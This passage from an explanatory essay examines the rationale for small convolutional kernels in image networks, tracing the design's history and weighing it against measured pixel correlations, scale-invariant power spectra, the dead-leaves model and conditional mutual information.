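# Why small convolutional kernels suit images: pixel correlations, locality and long-range structure

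## The claim, and how a convolutional network builds it in

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns from examples, usually to recognise what an image shows. Its layers process the image through windows a few pixels wide and apply the same learned numbers at every position. Such networks could recognise handwritten digits by the end of the 1980s. In 2012 one of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

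In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton justified their design by writing that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". These assumptions are stationarity, meaning that the statistics of an image are the same in every part of it, and "locality of pixel dependencies". They give the network far fewer connections and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than an ordinary network with layers of the same size, which makes it easier to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought its best possible performance would be "only slightly worse". They made this argument in the introduction and gave no measurements to support it. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues gave much the same reason, writing that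 pixels in a small neighbourhood vary together strongly and that the covariance falls off with distance.

"Locality" has different meanings in this literature. It can describe a network whose units each read only a small neighbourhood, pixels whose values depend mostly on their neighbours, or a label that can be determined from small pieces of the picture. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones, which is a fact about pictures, but then lists it among the properties that a network may have or lack. The paper finds it useful but not necessary for transformers, networks in which every part of the image can draw on every other. The AlexNet sentence makes the same shift, from how pixels depend on each other to how a network should read them, and does not mention the label.

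### Where the design came from

The small windows have a precedent in biology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in the brains of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They looked for each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light could influence the cell's firing. In 233 "simple" cells, the field consisted of excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, so the best stimulus was a slit or edge of light at one angle. For many of these cells, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, which they called "complex", responded in ways that a map made with small spots of light could not predict. One of them responded to a horizontal slit regardless of its exact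 position within the field.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this picture into a working model. He arranged artificial cells in planes and gave every cell in a plane the same input weights, shifted to a different place in the image. Cells in deeper layers had larger receptive fields, and those in the last layer covered the whole input. The model learned without labels. Fukushima acknowledged that copying weights across a plane was a hypothesis, because nobody knew whether real synapses develop in step like that or what mechanism could make them do so.

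The version that lasted came from AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1989. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a convolutional network on zip codes from real mail. They used back-propagation, which works out how each weight affects the error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. They gave separate reasons for its two main restrictions. Units should take input from small neighbourhoods because shape recognition works well by detecting local features and combining them. Units in different places should share weights because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere in it.

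The original 1989 argument for small windows was about the task, in that shapes are made of parts, and did not involve correlation between pixels. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) added a second argument, about pixel statistics, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. They wrote that local features help because nearby pixels are highly correlated. Neighbouring pixels therefore fall into a small number of configurations, such as edges and corners, which a later layer can combine. The AlexNet paper kept only the argument about pixel statistics.

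### What the layer computes

Write $x_c(i,j)$ for the value of an image at row $i$ and column $j$ in colour channel $c$. A convolutional layer with a 3×3 window computes, at every position,

$$y_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_k(u,v,c)\;x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

The numbers $w_k$ form the kernel, or filter. A 3×3 kernel has 27 of them when the image has three colour channels. The layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value it lies over, adds up the products, and moves on to the next position. The resulting grid is a feature map, and a layer usually has many kernels, each with its own map. The network then adds a constant (confusingly also called a bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The mathematical definition of convolution also flips the kernel before sliding it, but this makes no difference when training chooses the weights.

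Suppose the three weights in every row of the kernel are −1, 0 and +1. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is zero. The output is large where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right. The feature map therefore marks vertical edges of that kind, and training can produce such kernels without anyone designing them.

Compare a fully connected layer, in which every unit reads every input value:

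$$y_k(i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{p,q} W_k(i,j;\,p,q,c)\;x_c(p,q)$$

In a fully connected layer, each output unit has a separate weight for every input value. Two restrictions turn this layer into a convolution. Locality of the network means that $W_k$ is zero unless the pixel $(p,q)$ lies in the small window around $(i,j)$. Weight sharing means that $W_k$ depends only on the offset between the two positions, $(p-i,\,q-j)$. A layer can have either restriction without the other. A locally connected layer keeps the small windows but has separate weights at each position. A convolution with a kernel as large as the image shares its weights across positions but has no locality.

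Because of weight sharing, shifting the input by five pixels shifts the feature map by five pixels, apart from effects at the border. Locality instead adds information about which pixels are neighbours. As LeCun and colleagues pointed out in 1998, the pixels can be fed to a fully connected network in any fixed order without affecting the outcome of training. A convolutional network, however, depends on how the pixels are arranged in the grid.

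A fully connected layer can compute anything a convolutional layer of the same size can, because both restrictions in the formulas only narrow the choice of weights. Any advantage of small kernels must therefore come from lower computation and memory use or from how the network learns.

### Counting the weights

Simonyan and Zisserman (2015), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, start their networks with a layer that takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and produces 64 feature maps of the same size. That is 150,528 input values and 3,211,264 output units. Leaving out the added constants, the number of weights depends on the two restrictions like this:

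| | Separate weights at each position | Same weights at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit reads the whole image | 4.8×10¹¹ (fully connected) | 9.6 million |
| Each unit reads a 3×3 window | 86.7 million (locally connected) | 1,728 (convolutional) |

The 9.6 million figure assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, so that every weight in a full-size kernel always has a pixel to multiply. At four bytes per weight, the fully connected layer would take up about 1.9 terabytes. The locally connected layer alone has more weights than all of AlexNet, which has 60 million.

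In the table, going from the whole image to a 3×3 window cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 5,575, and sharing the weights cuts it by a factor of 50,176, the number of positions. For 3×3 windows, the reduction factor from sharing is nine times the factor from locality, whatever the size of the image. Sharing assumes stationarity, which is a different claim from the one about nearby and distant pixels. The small number in the bottom right corner is therefore poor evidence for the locality argument alone. Comparing entries within a single column isolates the effect of locality.

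### How small windows come to see large regions

A single 3×3 layer cannot relate two pixels that are ten apart. Stacking solves this. A unit in the second layer reads a 3×3 block of first-layer units, each of which reads a 3×3 block of pixels, and because these blocks overlap the unit's receptive field is 5×5 pixels. (In a network the receptive field is the set of input pixels that can influence a given unit.) Each further layer adds one pixel on every side, so after $L$ layers the field is

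$$2L+1$$

pixels wide. That is slow growth. To span an image 224 pixels wide, a unit would need 112 such layers beneath it.

In practice designers shrink the grid between layers, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. After one such halving, neighbouring units sit two pixels apart in the original image, so a 3×3 layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two. After two halvings it widens the field by eight. The sixteen-layer network of Simonyan and Zisserman has thirteen 3×3 convolutional layers in five groups, with a halving after each group. The thirteen layers alone would give a field 27 pixels wide, and the halvings increase this to 212. These theoretical widths count every pixel that has any influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the pixels with an appreciable effect occupy only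 a fraction of the theoretical field.

Three stacked 3×3 layers have the same receptive field as a single 7×7 layer but fewer weights. If every layer has $C$ input and $C$ output feature maps, the stack has $3\times 9\,C^2 = 27C^2$ weights and the 7×7 layer has $49C^2$, which is 81% more. The stack also applies a nonlinear function three times instead of once. Simonyan and Zisserman compared one of their networks with a shallower version that used 5×5 kernels, and the deeper network with smaller kernels had the lower error. Because depth and kernel size changed together, the result supports the combination rather than small kernels in particular.

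The arithmetic holds only if the number of maps stays constant. At the start of a network, where three colour channels become 64 maps, a stack of three 3×3 layers has more weights than one 7×7 layer (75,456 against 9,408), because the second and third layers already work on 64 maps. AlexNet used 11×11 kernels in its first layer, 5×5 in the second and 3×3 in the remaining three convolutional layers. The preference for 3×3 comes from the number of weights that stacked layers need, not from the claim about pixel dependencies, which gives no reason to choose three pixels over eleven.

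### When a built-in assumption is sound

Many functions fit any finite set of training images equally well but give different outputs on new ones. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favor some of these functions before it has seen the data. Battaglia and colleagues write that such a bias usually trades flexibility for lower sample complexity, meaning that the learner needs fewer examples to reach a given error. They add that a mismatched bias can hurt performance by imposing constraints that are too strong.

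A bias is sound, then, if it rules out only functions the task does not need and lets the learner learn the functions it favours from fewer examples. A network that reads only the top left pixel learns from very few images but is useless, because it rules out functions the task needs. If a bias rules out only unneeded functions, the network may still need just as many examples as before to learn the rest. Le Cun and colleagues followed nearly the same rule in 1989, when they aimed for as few free parameters as possible "without overly reducing the computational power of the network".

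LeCun and colleagues also gave a rough formula for the trade in their 1998 paper. The gap between the error on new images and the error on the training images behaves approximately as

$$E_{\text{test}}-E_{\text{train}} \approx k\left(\frac{h}{P}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is the effective capacity of the model (roughly, how rich a set of functions it can fit), $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. Halve the capacity and half as many examples give the same gap. But if the restriction has removed functions that the task needs, the training error itself goes up, and a small gap is then no comfort.

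$h$ is not the same as the number of weights, so the table above does not prove that convolution saves data. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. Its designers estimated that each image supplied about 10 bits of constraint. That makes 12 million bits in all, too few to determine that many parameters without considerable overfitting (fitting accidents of the training set). They countered overfitting with altered copies of the images and with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, and the network worked. Its five convolutional layers, going by their kernel sizes, hold only about 2.3 million of the weights, yet removing any one of them made the results worse. The number of weights determines how much storage a layer needs, but it takes a theorem or an experiment to establish how much data the layer needs to learn.

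A prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* presents the network's success as a victory of general-purpose learning over vision systems that experts design by hand. A few paragraphs later, though, the paper still says that convolutional networks make strong and mostly correct assumptions about images. The network lacks most of the hand design of earlier systems but keeps the local windows, which build in one of those assumptions.

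### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the usual justification for small kernels has four steps:

1. Distant pixels add little to what nearby ones already tell.
2. Local evidence is enough to build up the label.
3. Stacked small kernels can express functions that build up a label in this way.
4. A network of small kernels therefore needs fewer examples to learn them.

The argument is weakest between its first two steps. The first, that distant pixels add little, is a claim about images, and its truth doesn't depend on how they are labelled. Suppose every pixel in an image is made black or white by the toss of a fair coin. Distant pixels then carry no information about a given pixel, so the first step holds perfectly. Now let the label be "yes" if the top left and bottom right corners have the same colour. No window smaller than the image gives any information about the label, because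 it contains at most one of those corners, and one corner alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty.

A label can also be local when the strongest pixel dependencies are not. Suppose the right half of every picture is an exact mirror image of the left, and the task is to detect whether there is a red dot anywhere. A pixel's neighbours leave its value somewhat uncertain, while its distant mirror image gives the value exactly, so the first step fails. Yet one small window is enough to find the dot. Either kind of locality can therefore occur without the other, and if they occur together in photographs, that depends on the photographs and the questions people ask about them.

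The second step also needs a limit on what "build up" allows. If later layers may combine the local evidence in any way, the step rules nothing out, since every function of an image is some combination of single pixels, including the two-corner rule. The combining must be simple, or at least go in stages that are each simple. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down make a seven. Each piece fits in a small window, and only the approximate arrangement of the pieces matters.

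In the third step, the receptive field must cover the relevant pixels, but that does not guarantee that a network of reasonable size can compute the right function of them. The "therefore" in the fourth step obscures the problem that counting weights did not resolve.

The steps after the first don't use the dependence between pixels. If the label does come from local evidence and small kernels can express the rule, the case for needing fewer examples can be made without it. The 1998 paper suggests one way that pixel statistics might still matter. If neighbouring pixels vary together so strongly that small patches come in only a few kinds, a layer of small kernels has only those kinds to learn. That would make local features easier to learn, but not sufficient for the label. It also relies on how strongly nearby pixels depend on each other, whereas the first step is about how little distant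 pixels add.

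## How the correlation between pixels falls with distance

The claim that distant pixels add little information beyond what nearby ones provide usually rests on the observation that two neighbouring pixels have similar values, while two distant pixels resemble each other less. Television engineers were measuring this similarity in the 1950s, and vision researchers took it up later. Their measurements confirm the observation, but similarity declines with distance much more slowly than the phrase "locality of pixel dependencies" suggests.

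### The correlation function and the power spectrum

Take a large collection of photographs and write $\phi(x)$ for the brightness at position $x$. Most of the studies below use the logarithm of the light intensity and subtract the photograph's own average, so $\phi$ is positive where a picture is brighter than its average and negative where it is darker. The correlation function is

$$C(d)=\langle\,\phi(x)\,\phi(x+d)\,\rangle$$

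where the angle brackets mean an average over all photographs and all positions $x$. If two pixels separated by $d$ tend to lie on the same side of the average, their product is mostly positive and $C(d)$ is large. Dividing by $C(0)$, the variance of a single pixel, gives the correlation coefficient $\rho(d)$. It is 1 when the two pixels always match and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The power spectrum describes the same statistics in terms of waves. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from slow swells that cross the picture once to ripples that repeat every few pixels, and the power spectrum $S(k)$ is the average squared strength of the waves with spatial frequency $k$. If image statistics are the same everywhere, each function is the Fourier transform of the other:

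$$S(k)=\int C(d)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k\cdot d}\,\mathrm{d}d,\qquad C(d)=\int S(k)\,e^{2\pi i\,k\cdot d}\,\mathrm{d}k$$

This is the Wiener–Khinchin theorem. *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* uses the second formula to compute correlations from the spectrum. A low-frequency wave raises or lowers the values of widely separated pixels together, so images with strong low frequencies have correlations over long distances.

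### Measurements at several distances

For *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek photographed woods in New Jersey in spring. They stopped at random points along a path and turned the camera until no nearby object was in the frame, tilting it by less than 10 degrees to avoid sky and ground. They took 45 pictures with a wide lens covering 15 degrees of the visual field and 25 with a long lens covering about 3 degrees, and kept the central 256×256 pixels of each.

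Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, used these photographs to measure how well one pixel predicts another. The best guess was a fixed fraction of the known pixel's value, and when both pixels have the same variance, this fraction is the correlation coefficient. Predicting a pixel from the one directly above or below it left an error nearly 70% as large as predicting it with no known pixel, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. As the distance $d$ between the pixels grew, the fraction fell in proportion to $d^{-0.31}$.

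A much larger collection gives higher values. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, analysed about 4,000 photographs of 1024×1536 pixels. They measured the average squared difference between two pixels,

$$D(d)=\langle\,|\phi(x+d)-\phi(x)|^2\,\rangle = 2C(0)-2C(d)$$

which has the advantage that the unknown overall brightness of each photograph cancels out. Single pixels had a standard deviation of 0.79, and the difference between horizontal neighbours had one of 0.26. The correlation between neighbours is therefore $1-0.26^2/(2\times0.79^2)$, or about 0.95. The table combines this figure with values from the curve that Huang and Mumford fitted at larger separations, and with the woodland values that follow from Ruderman's fractions.

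| Separation in pixels | Woodland photographs (Ruderman) | 4,000 photographs (Huang and Mumford) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.7 | about 0.95 |
| 4 | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |
| 16 | about 0.3 | about 0.7 |

The squared correlation between two pixels is the share of one pixel's variance that a linear prediction from the other explains. In the woods, that share drops from a half at one pixel to about a tenth at sixteen. In the larger collection, it is still about a half at sixteen pixels, a distance far larger than a 3×3 window spans. Huang and Mumford fitted their curve over 200 pixels, and within that range $D$ never exceeded about 0.8, so the correlation was still at least 0.36.

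The two collections probably differ so much because the woodland study kept sky out of the frame, while many of the 4,000 photographs include a strip of it, much brighter than everything below. The sky also affects the vertical and horizontal directions differently. Huang and Mumford found that pixels become dissimilar faster along the vertical than the horizontal, because one end of a long vertical line is often in the sky and the other on the ground. In the woodland images, with their tree trunks, Ruderman found that correlations were strongest along the vertical. There is therefore no single curve for natural images, and any figure for the correlation between neighbouring pixels applies to a particular set of pictures.

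Long-range correlations appear in more than one image collection. In *Design of a Trichromatic Cone Array*, Garrigan, Ratliff and colleagues (2010) analysed 176 daylight scenes from the Okavango Delta in Botswana to study the eye's colour receptors. The correlation fell with separation but remained positive between points half an image apart.

### A decline with no length scale

Ruderman and Bialek found that the power spectrum of their woodland photographs follows a power law,

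$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{\,2-\eta}},\qquad \eta=0.19\pm0.01$$

over a roughly 300-fold range of spatial frequencies. Here $A$ is a constant that sets the overall contrast, and $\eta$ is a small correction to an exponent of 2. Doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5 wherever one starts. A spectrum such as $e^{-k/k_0}$ would behave differently, because it has a typical frequency $k_0$ above which the power soon vanishes.

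This property, called scale invariance, means that the statistics of a collection of photographs stay the same, up to an overall factor for contrast, if the photographer zooms in or out. It need not hold for each picture. For example, a photograph of a wall may look different from an enlargement of itself.

The power law means that the correlation function falls in proportion to $d^{-\eta}$, apart from an added constant. With $\eta=0.19$, doubling the distance lowers this term by 12%, and multiplying the distance by ten lowers it by 35%. Reducing the term to a tenth takes a distance about 180,000 times as long. An exponential decline, $e^{-d/\xi}$, has a characteristic length $\xi$. It drops to a tenth at $2.3\,\xi$ and is below one part in 20,000 at $10\,\xi$. If pixel correlations declined this way, a designer could measure $\xi$ and choose a kernel to match. A power law has no such length,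 so there is no distance at which one could call the correlation negligible. Magnets show the same behaviour at the exact temperature where they lose their magnetism, and physicists describe it as an infinite correlation length.

Ruderman and Bialek also tested scale invariance without using the spectrum. They replaced every block of $N\times N$ pixels with its average, for $N$ up to 32, and compared the distributions of these averages. After rescaling to equal width, all six curves coincided. According to Ruderman's longer paper, the width fell roughly as $N^{-0.2}$. Averaging 1,024 pixels ($N=32$) therefore only about halves the spread, whereas it would reduce the spread to 1/32 if the pixels were independent.

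The exponent varies between images, and the power law fails at larger distances. Ruderman obtained $\eta\approx-0.3$ for pictures of beaches, and *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of an Okavango photograph. Huang and Mumford recovered $\eta=0.19$ between 4 and 32 pixels, but at larger distances they needed an additional term proportional to distance, so the correlation there falls faster than the power law predicts. Even in the woodland pictures, the correlation coefficient changed from a power law to an exponential decline beyond about 20 pixels. Some departure from the power law is unavoidable, because subtracting a photograph's average makes its deviations sum to zero, so negative correlations at some distances must balance the positive ones at short range.

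Ruderman thought mutual information might be a more fundamental measure than the correlation coefficient. It captures every kind of statistical relation between two pixels, including nonlinear ones, and in the woodland photographs it followed a power law in distance. The measurements support the claim that the correlation extends over a large part of the frame, but an infinite range is an idealisation that no finite photograph can satisfy.

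### What the correlation function leaves out

The average and the correlation function don't describe pixel values completely, because the values don't have a joint Gaussian distribution. On a logarithmic plot a Gaussian is a parabola, but the woodland histograms have nearly straight tails, so very bright and very dark values are far more common than in a Gaussian. Averages of many independent numbers become Gaussian, but Ruderman and Bialek's averages over blocks of pixels did not, even with 1,024 pixels per block. They took this as another sign that pixels vary together over long distances.

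When a 2×2 linear filter whose weights sum to zero was applied to the photographs, its outputs followed an exponential distribution over nearly four orders of magnitude in probability. Many values were near zero, and a few were very large. Almost any local linear filter whose weights sum to zero gave the same kind of distribution. A convolutional layer applies filters like these before its nonlinear step, so no choice of small kernel removes this non-Gaussian structure by itself.

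Ruderman and Bialek explained the long tails by comparing images with music. A recording of *The Blue Danube* also has an exponential distribution of amplitudes, because quiet and loud passages each last for a while. Similarly, photographs have low-contrast regions, such as a bank of mist, and high-contrast ones, such as foliage. When they subtracted the local average from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation, the distribution became very nearly Gaussian. Neighboring regions of an image therefore tend to have similar contrast, which the correlation function does not show.

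Ruderman points out that random Gaussian images bear no structural resemblance to natural scenes, and one can give such an image any power spectrum. A photograph of a forest and an image of random noise can therefore have identical correlations at every distance, though only the photograph contains objects to recognise. An argument for small kernels based on the correlation function alone would apply equally to both.

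### Objects of every size

Ruderman returned to the question in 1997 and proposed a reason for the power law, which Batterman and Woodward (2025) describe in detail in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. If you drop cardboard cut-outs at random places on the floor until they cover it, each painted a single random shade of grey, the pile forms a crude image when seen from above. It has regions of even brightness with sharp edges, and nearer objects hide parts of the ones behind.

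Now pick two points a distance $d$ apart and look for the topmost cut-out that covers at least one of them. If it covers both, they show the same object. If it covers only one, the other point shows something lower in the pile. Let $p_2(d)$ be the chance that a randomly placed cut-out covers both points, and $p_1(d)$ the chance that it covers exactly one. The probability that the two points show the same object is then

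$$P_{\text{same}}(d)=\frac{p_2(d)}{p_1(d)+p_2(d)}$$

Because the shades are independent, points on different objects have zero correlation, while points on the same object match exactly. The correlation function is therefore

$$C(d)=C_0\,P_{\text{same}}(d)$$

where $C_0$ is the variance of the shades. If the apparent sizes of the objects follow a power law, so does $P_{\text{same}}$, and so does the correlation. Apparent size depends both on how big a thing is and on how far away it is, since a pebble at one's feet can fill as much of the frame as a distant boulder. That makes a wide spread of sizes plausible for almost any scene.

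To compare the model with photographs, Ruderman divided pictures by hand into objects such as the stream, the rocks, the riverbank and a log. He counted leaves as parts of their tree and conceded that there is no entirely objective way to do this. He found that the power law requires only that the chance of not crossing an object's border scales with distance and that correlation is nearly uniform inside the border. He also turned every pixel of the woodland photographs black or white, which destroys the shading and leaves mostly outlines. The exponent $\eta$ changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. The correlations evidently depend more on where regions begin and end than on the exact brightness inside them.

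If the collage account is right, correlation falls with distance mainly because pixels farther apart are less likely to show the same thing. Pixels at opposite ends of a wall may match as well as adjacent ones do, and neighbours separated by an edge may be unrelated.

Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, ran the model with objects of limited size. They made 40,000 black-and-white images of 50×50 pixels by piling up circles with radii of at most 19 pixels. The correlation reached zero at a distance of about 12 pixels, as expected when no object is large. They also collected 5,000 natural images of the same width, in which the correlation fell quickly too, but with a much wider scatter. This conflicts less with the Botswana scenes than it seems to, because 12 pixels is about a quarter of the width of these small images, and the same fraction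 of an image 1,000 pixels wide would be 240 pixels. The distance in pixels over which correlation extends therefore depends on the image's resolution, while a 3×3 kernel is always three pixels wide.

### Does this structure explain why networks generalise?

Batterman and Woodward use these findings in a larger argument about why deep networks generalise. These networks often have more parameters than training examples, and classical learning theory gives no useful guarantee that such a model will do well on new images. Batterman and Woodward attribute this to the theory making no assumptions about the data, so that its guarantees must hold for any probability distribution. Real-world images follow particular distributions, smooth inside objects and abrupt at their edges, with similar statistics at every scale. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise because they learn and use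 this structure, and that they may fail on data without it.

They argue that correlations between two pixels can help a network decide whether both belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among three or more pixels. They tested this with Stephan Wojtowytsch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After turning each image black and white, they computed for every digit how often two pixels with a given offset are both white, then how often three are, with the third pixel displaced by 4 and 8 pixels along the two axes. The digits were distinctly easier to tell apart in maps of the three-pixel frequencies than in maps for pairs. They also cite work by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks first learn the averages of the classes, then the pairwise correlations and only later the higher-order ones.

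The power law is weaker evidence that the data are non-Gaussian than they suggest, both in Ruderman's photographs and in the modern image collections where Levi and Oz found similar laws. Ruderman had warned that the power spectrum cannot settle this, and in Levi and Oz's own comparison, artificial Gaussian data with suitable correlations show the same law. The digit experiment is better evidence because it tests triples directly.

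It also counts against the usual defence of small kernels. If pairwise correlations cannot separate the classes, their decline with distance cannot explain why a small window is enough for recognising things. Batterman and Woodward's argument doesn't depend on the informative triples being close together. A third pixel displaced by 4 and 8 lies well outside a 3×3 window. Their argument is about learning from structured data in general, and it would also apply to a fully connected network.

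### How much of the smoothness comes from taking the picture

Some of the similarity between neighbouring pixels may have little to do with what the picture shows. In *Why are images smooth?*, Feige (2014) lists three possible explanations for the smoothness: the world is smooth, lenses blur the image, or people choose smooth scenes to photograph. He then proves that some smoothness would appear even if none of these were true.

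Feige's model starts from a huge grid of cells with arbitrary intensities between 0 and 1. To produce an image, one picks a random position and one of $k$ zoom levels, each twice as coarse as the one before, and sets every pixel to the average of the cells it covers. He shows that the squared difference between adjacent pixels, averaged over all such images, is at most $1/k$, whatever the grid contains.

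A checkerboard shows why, because its neighbouring pixels differ strongly only at intermediate zoom levels. From far away, each pixel averages many squares and the whole image is grey. From close up, each square fills many pixels, so most neighbours match. More generally, when neighbouring pixels differ strongly at one level, merging them at the next level averages those differences away. The total variation is limited, so a scene with much of it at one zoom level has less at the others.

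Feige gives an example with subjects from one centimetre to ten kilometres across, or about 20 zoom levels. The average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is then at most 1/20, while for random pairs of pixels in a 1024×1024 image it can be as high as 1/4. Neighbours in such a world would have a correlation of at least about 0.8, without any assumption that surfaces are smooth. This figure is not directly comparable with the measured 0.95, which is for logarithms of intensity in photographs that people chose to take. But it means that a high correlation between neighbours is weak evidence of anything special about the scene.

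Cameras also contribute to the correlation between nearby pixels. In the Okavango photograph, *Multiscale relevance of natural images* attributes the shape of the spectrum at the highest frequencies to calibration, optical blur or later processing, whatever the content of the patch. These frequencies correspond to the shortest distances, the ones a 3×3 kernel spans. Because the correlations at these distances come partly from the camera, they are a poor guide to which details matter for recognising an object, though they are just as real for a network, which has to learn from pictures as cameras produce them.

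### Recovering the grid from scrambled pixels

To test whether "near" means anything beyond the order in which a file stores its pixels, one can scramble the pixels of every image in the same way and try to recover the pixels' original positions from their correlations.

In 2007 Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, did this with photographs of objects on cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27×27 pixels. LeCun and Denker had conjectured in 1992 that the two-dimensional layout of an image is a very strong assumption, one that would take a huge amount of information to specify. Le Roux and colleagues computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between every pair of pixels across the images and converted it into a distance,

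$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{-\log|\rho_{ij}|}$$

They used the absolute value because two pixels with strongly opposite values are also likely to be close, for instance on either side of an edge. The Isomap algorithm then linked each pixel to the four with the smallest distances, measured longer distances along chains of these links, and laid out all the pixels on a plane.

They compared the result with the true grid, allowing for rotation, reflection and scaling. With 10 images the typical error was 9.25 pixels, little better than the error of 11 from putting every pixel in the middle. The error fell to 2.43 with 50 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. The method also worked on handwritten digits, after they removed border pixels that hardly vary.

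Rahman and Nemenman scrambled their circle images and used a different algorithm, t-SNE, which prioritises placing close neighbours correctly. From only 157 images of 2,500 pixels each, they recovered a layout in which the distances between pixels had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances. They could also tell that the pixels belong on a plane rather than on a line or in a higher-dimensional space, whereas Le Roux and colleagues had set their algorithm to look for two dimensions. The layout they learned from the circles also unscrambled natural photographs, because they had shuffled both sets in the same way.

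These experiments show that the pixels a 3×3 window groups together are ones that the correlations would also group together. They also show that the usable information about position lies in the correlations between nearby pixels. Le Roux and colleagues found that their correlation-based distance tracked the true distance only within a small neighbourhood, so a method that used it directly for far-apart pixels did worse than one that chained short steps. Rahman and Nemenman found that including too many neighbours made the layout worse, since weak correlations are mostly noise when there are few images. Le Roux and colleagues suggested that a system that can combine only some of its inputs at a time should combine those that depend on each other, which leads to local connections. That is a reasonable way to choose which inputs to group first, though it takes no account of the label.

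Battaglia and colleagues were therefore right that the covariance between pixels falls off with distance, but "distant pixels are weakly dependent" is true only by comparison with neighbours, because the correlation does not have a short range. In Huang and Mumford's photographs, a pixel sixteen places from the centre still has a correlation of about 0.7 with the central pixel, so a window that stops short of it leaves out strongly related pixels. A defence of small kernels has to rely on something correlation does not measure, which is how much a distant pixel adds to the information already in the pixels between it and the centre. If it adds little, leaving it out loses little information despite the high correlation, and this may be the case for the pixel sixteen places away.

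## What distant pixels add once the nearby ones are known

Conditional mutual information measures how much information a distant pixel adds once the nearer ones are known. Researchers have recently begun to estimate it for images, mostly to understand the networks that generate them.

### Conditional mutual information and the Markov length

The entropy $H$ of a group of pixels is the average number of bits needed to specify their values to some fixed precision. If two regions A and C depend on each other, specifying them together takes fewer bits than specifying them separately. The saving is their mutual information,

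$$I(A;C)=H(A)+H(C)-H(A,C)$$

which is zero exactly when the regions are independent.

Now let A be a small patch, B a ring around it, and C the rest of the image. The conditional mutual information

$$I(A;C\mid B)=H(A,B)+H(B,C)-H(A,B,C)-H(B)$$

is what C tells about A when one already has B. The information that the whole surroundings give about the patch then splits into two parts:

$$I(A;B,C)=I(A;B)+I(A;C\mid B)$$

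The first part comes from the ring, and the second is what the rest of the image adds. The usual argument for small kernels holds only if the second part is small. Correlation between distant pixels relates to $I(A;C)$, which does not appear in this equation.

$I(A;C)$ can be larger or smaller than $I(A;C\mid B)$. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses set the colours of pixels A and C, and pixel B is black if they match and white if they don't. A and C are independent, so $I(A;C)=0$. But once B is known, C determines A, so $I(A;C\mid B)$ is one bit. The argument for small kernels could still hold in the opposite case, where A and C are strongly correlated but C adds no information about A once B is known.

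Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, use this division into patch, ring and remainder to define a length. If the ring is $r$ pixels wide and

$$I(A;C\mid B)\le\gamma\,e^{-r/\xi}$$

for some constant $\gamma$, then $\xi$ is the Markov length. Once the ring is several Markov lengths wide, the pixels outside it add almost nothing. The power law of the correlations gave a designer no distance at which to cut off a window, whereas a finite Markov length would.

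### Long correlations from short links

Take a single row of pixels and generate each from the one before:

$$x_{i+1}=0.95\,x_i+\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\;\varepsilon_i$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh Gaussian random number with variance 1. Every pixel then has variance 1, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, about the value in Huang and Mumford's photographs. Pixels $d$ places apart have a correlation of $0.95^d$, which is still 0.36 at a distance of 20.

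Yet given its two neighbours, a pixel is independent of all the others, because any influence along the row has to pass through them. The best guess from the neighbours is

$$\hat{x}_i=\frac{0.95}{1+0.95^2}\,(x_{i-1}+x_{i+1})$$

or almost exactly their average, and its error has a variance of 0.05. Knowing the rest of the row does not reduce this error. In bits, a pixel 20 places away gives 0.1 bits about $x_i$ on its own. The two neighbours give 2.1 bits, and after them the distant pixel gives none.

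The same thing can happen in two dimensions, even when the correlations have no length scale. One can write any Gaussian distribution of images with mean zero using the inverse $Q$ of its covariance matrix:

$$p(\phi)\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}\,\phi_i\phi_j\Big)$$

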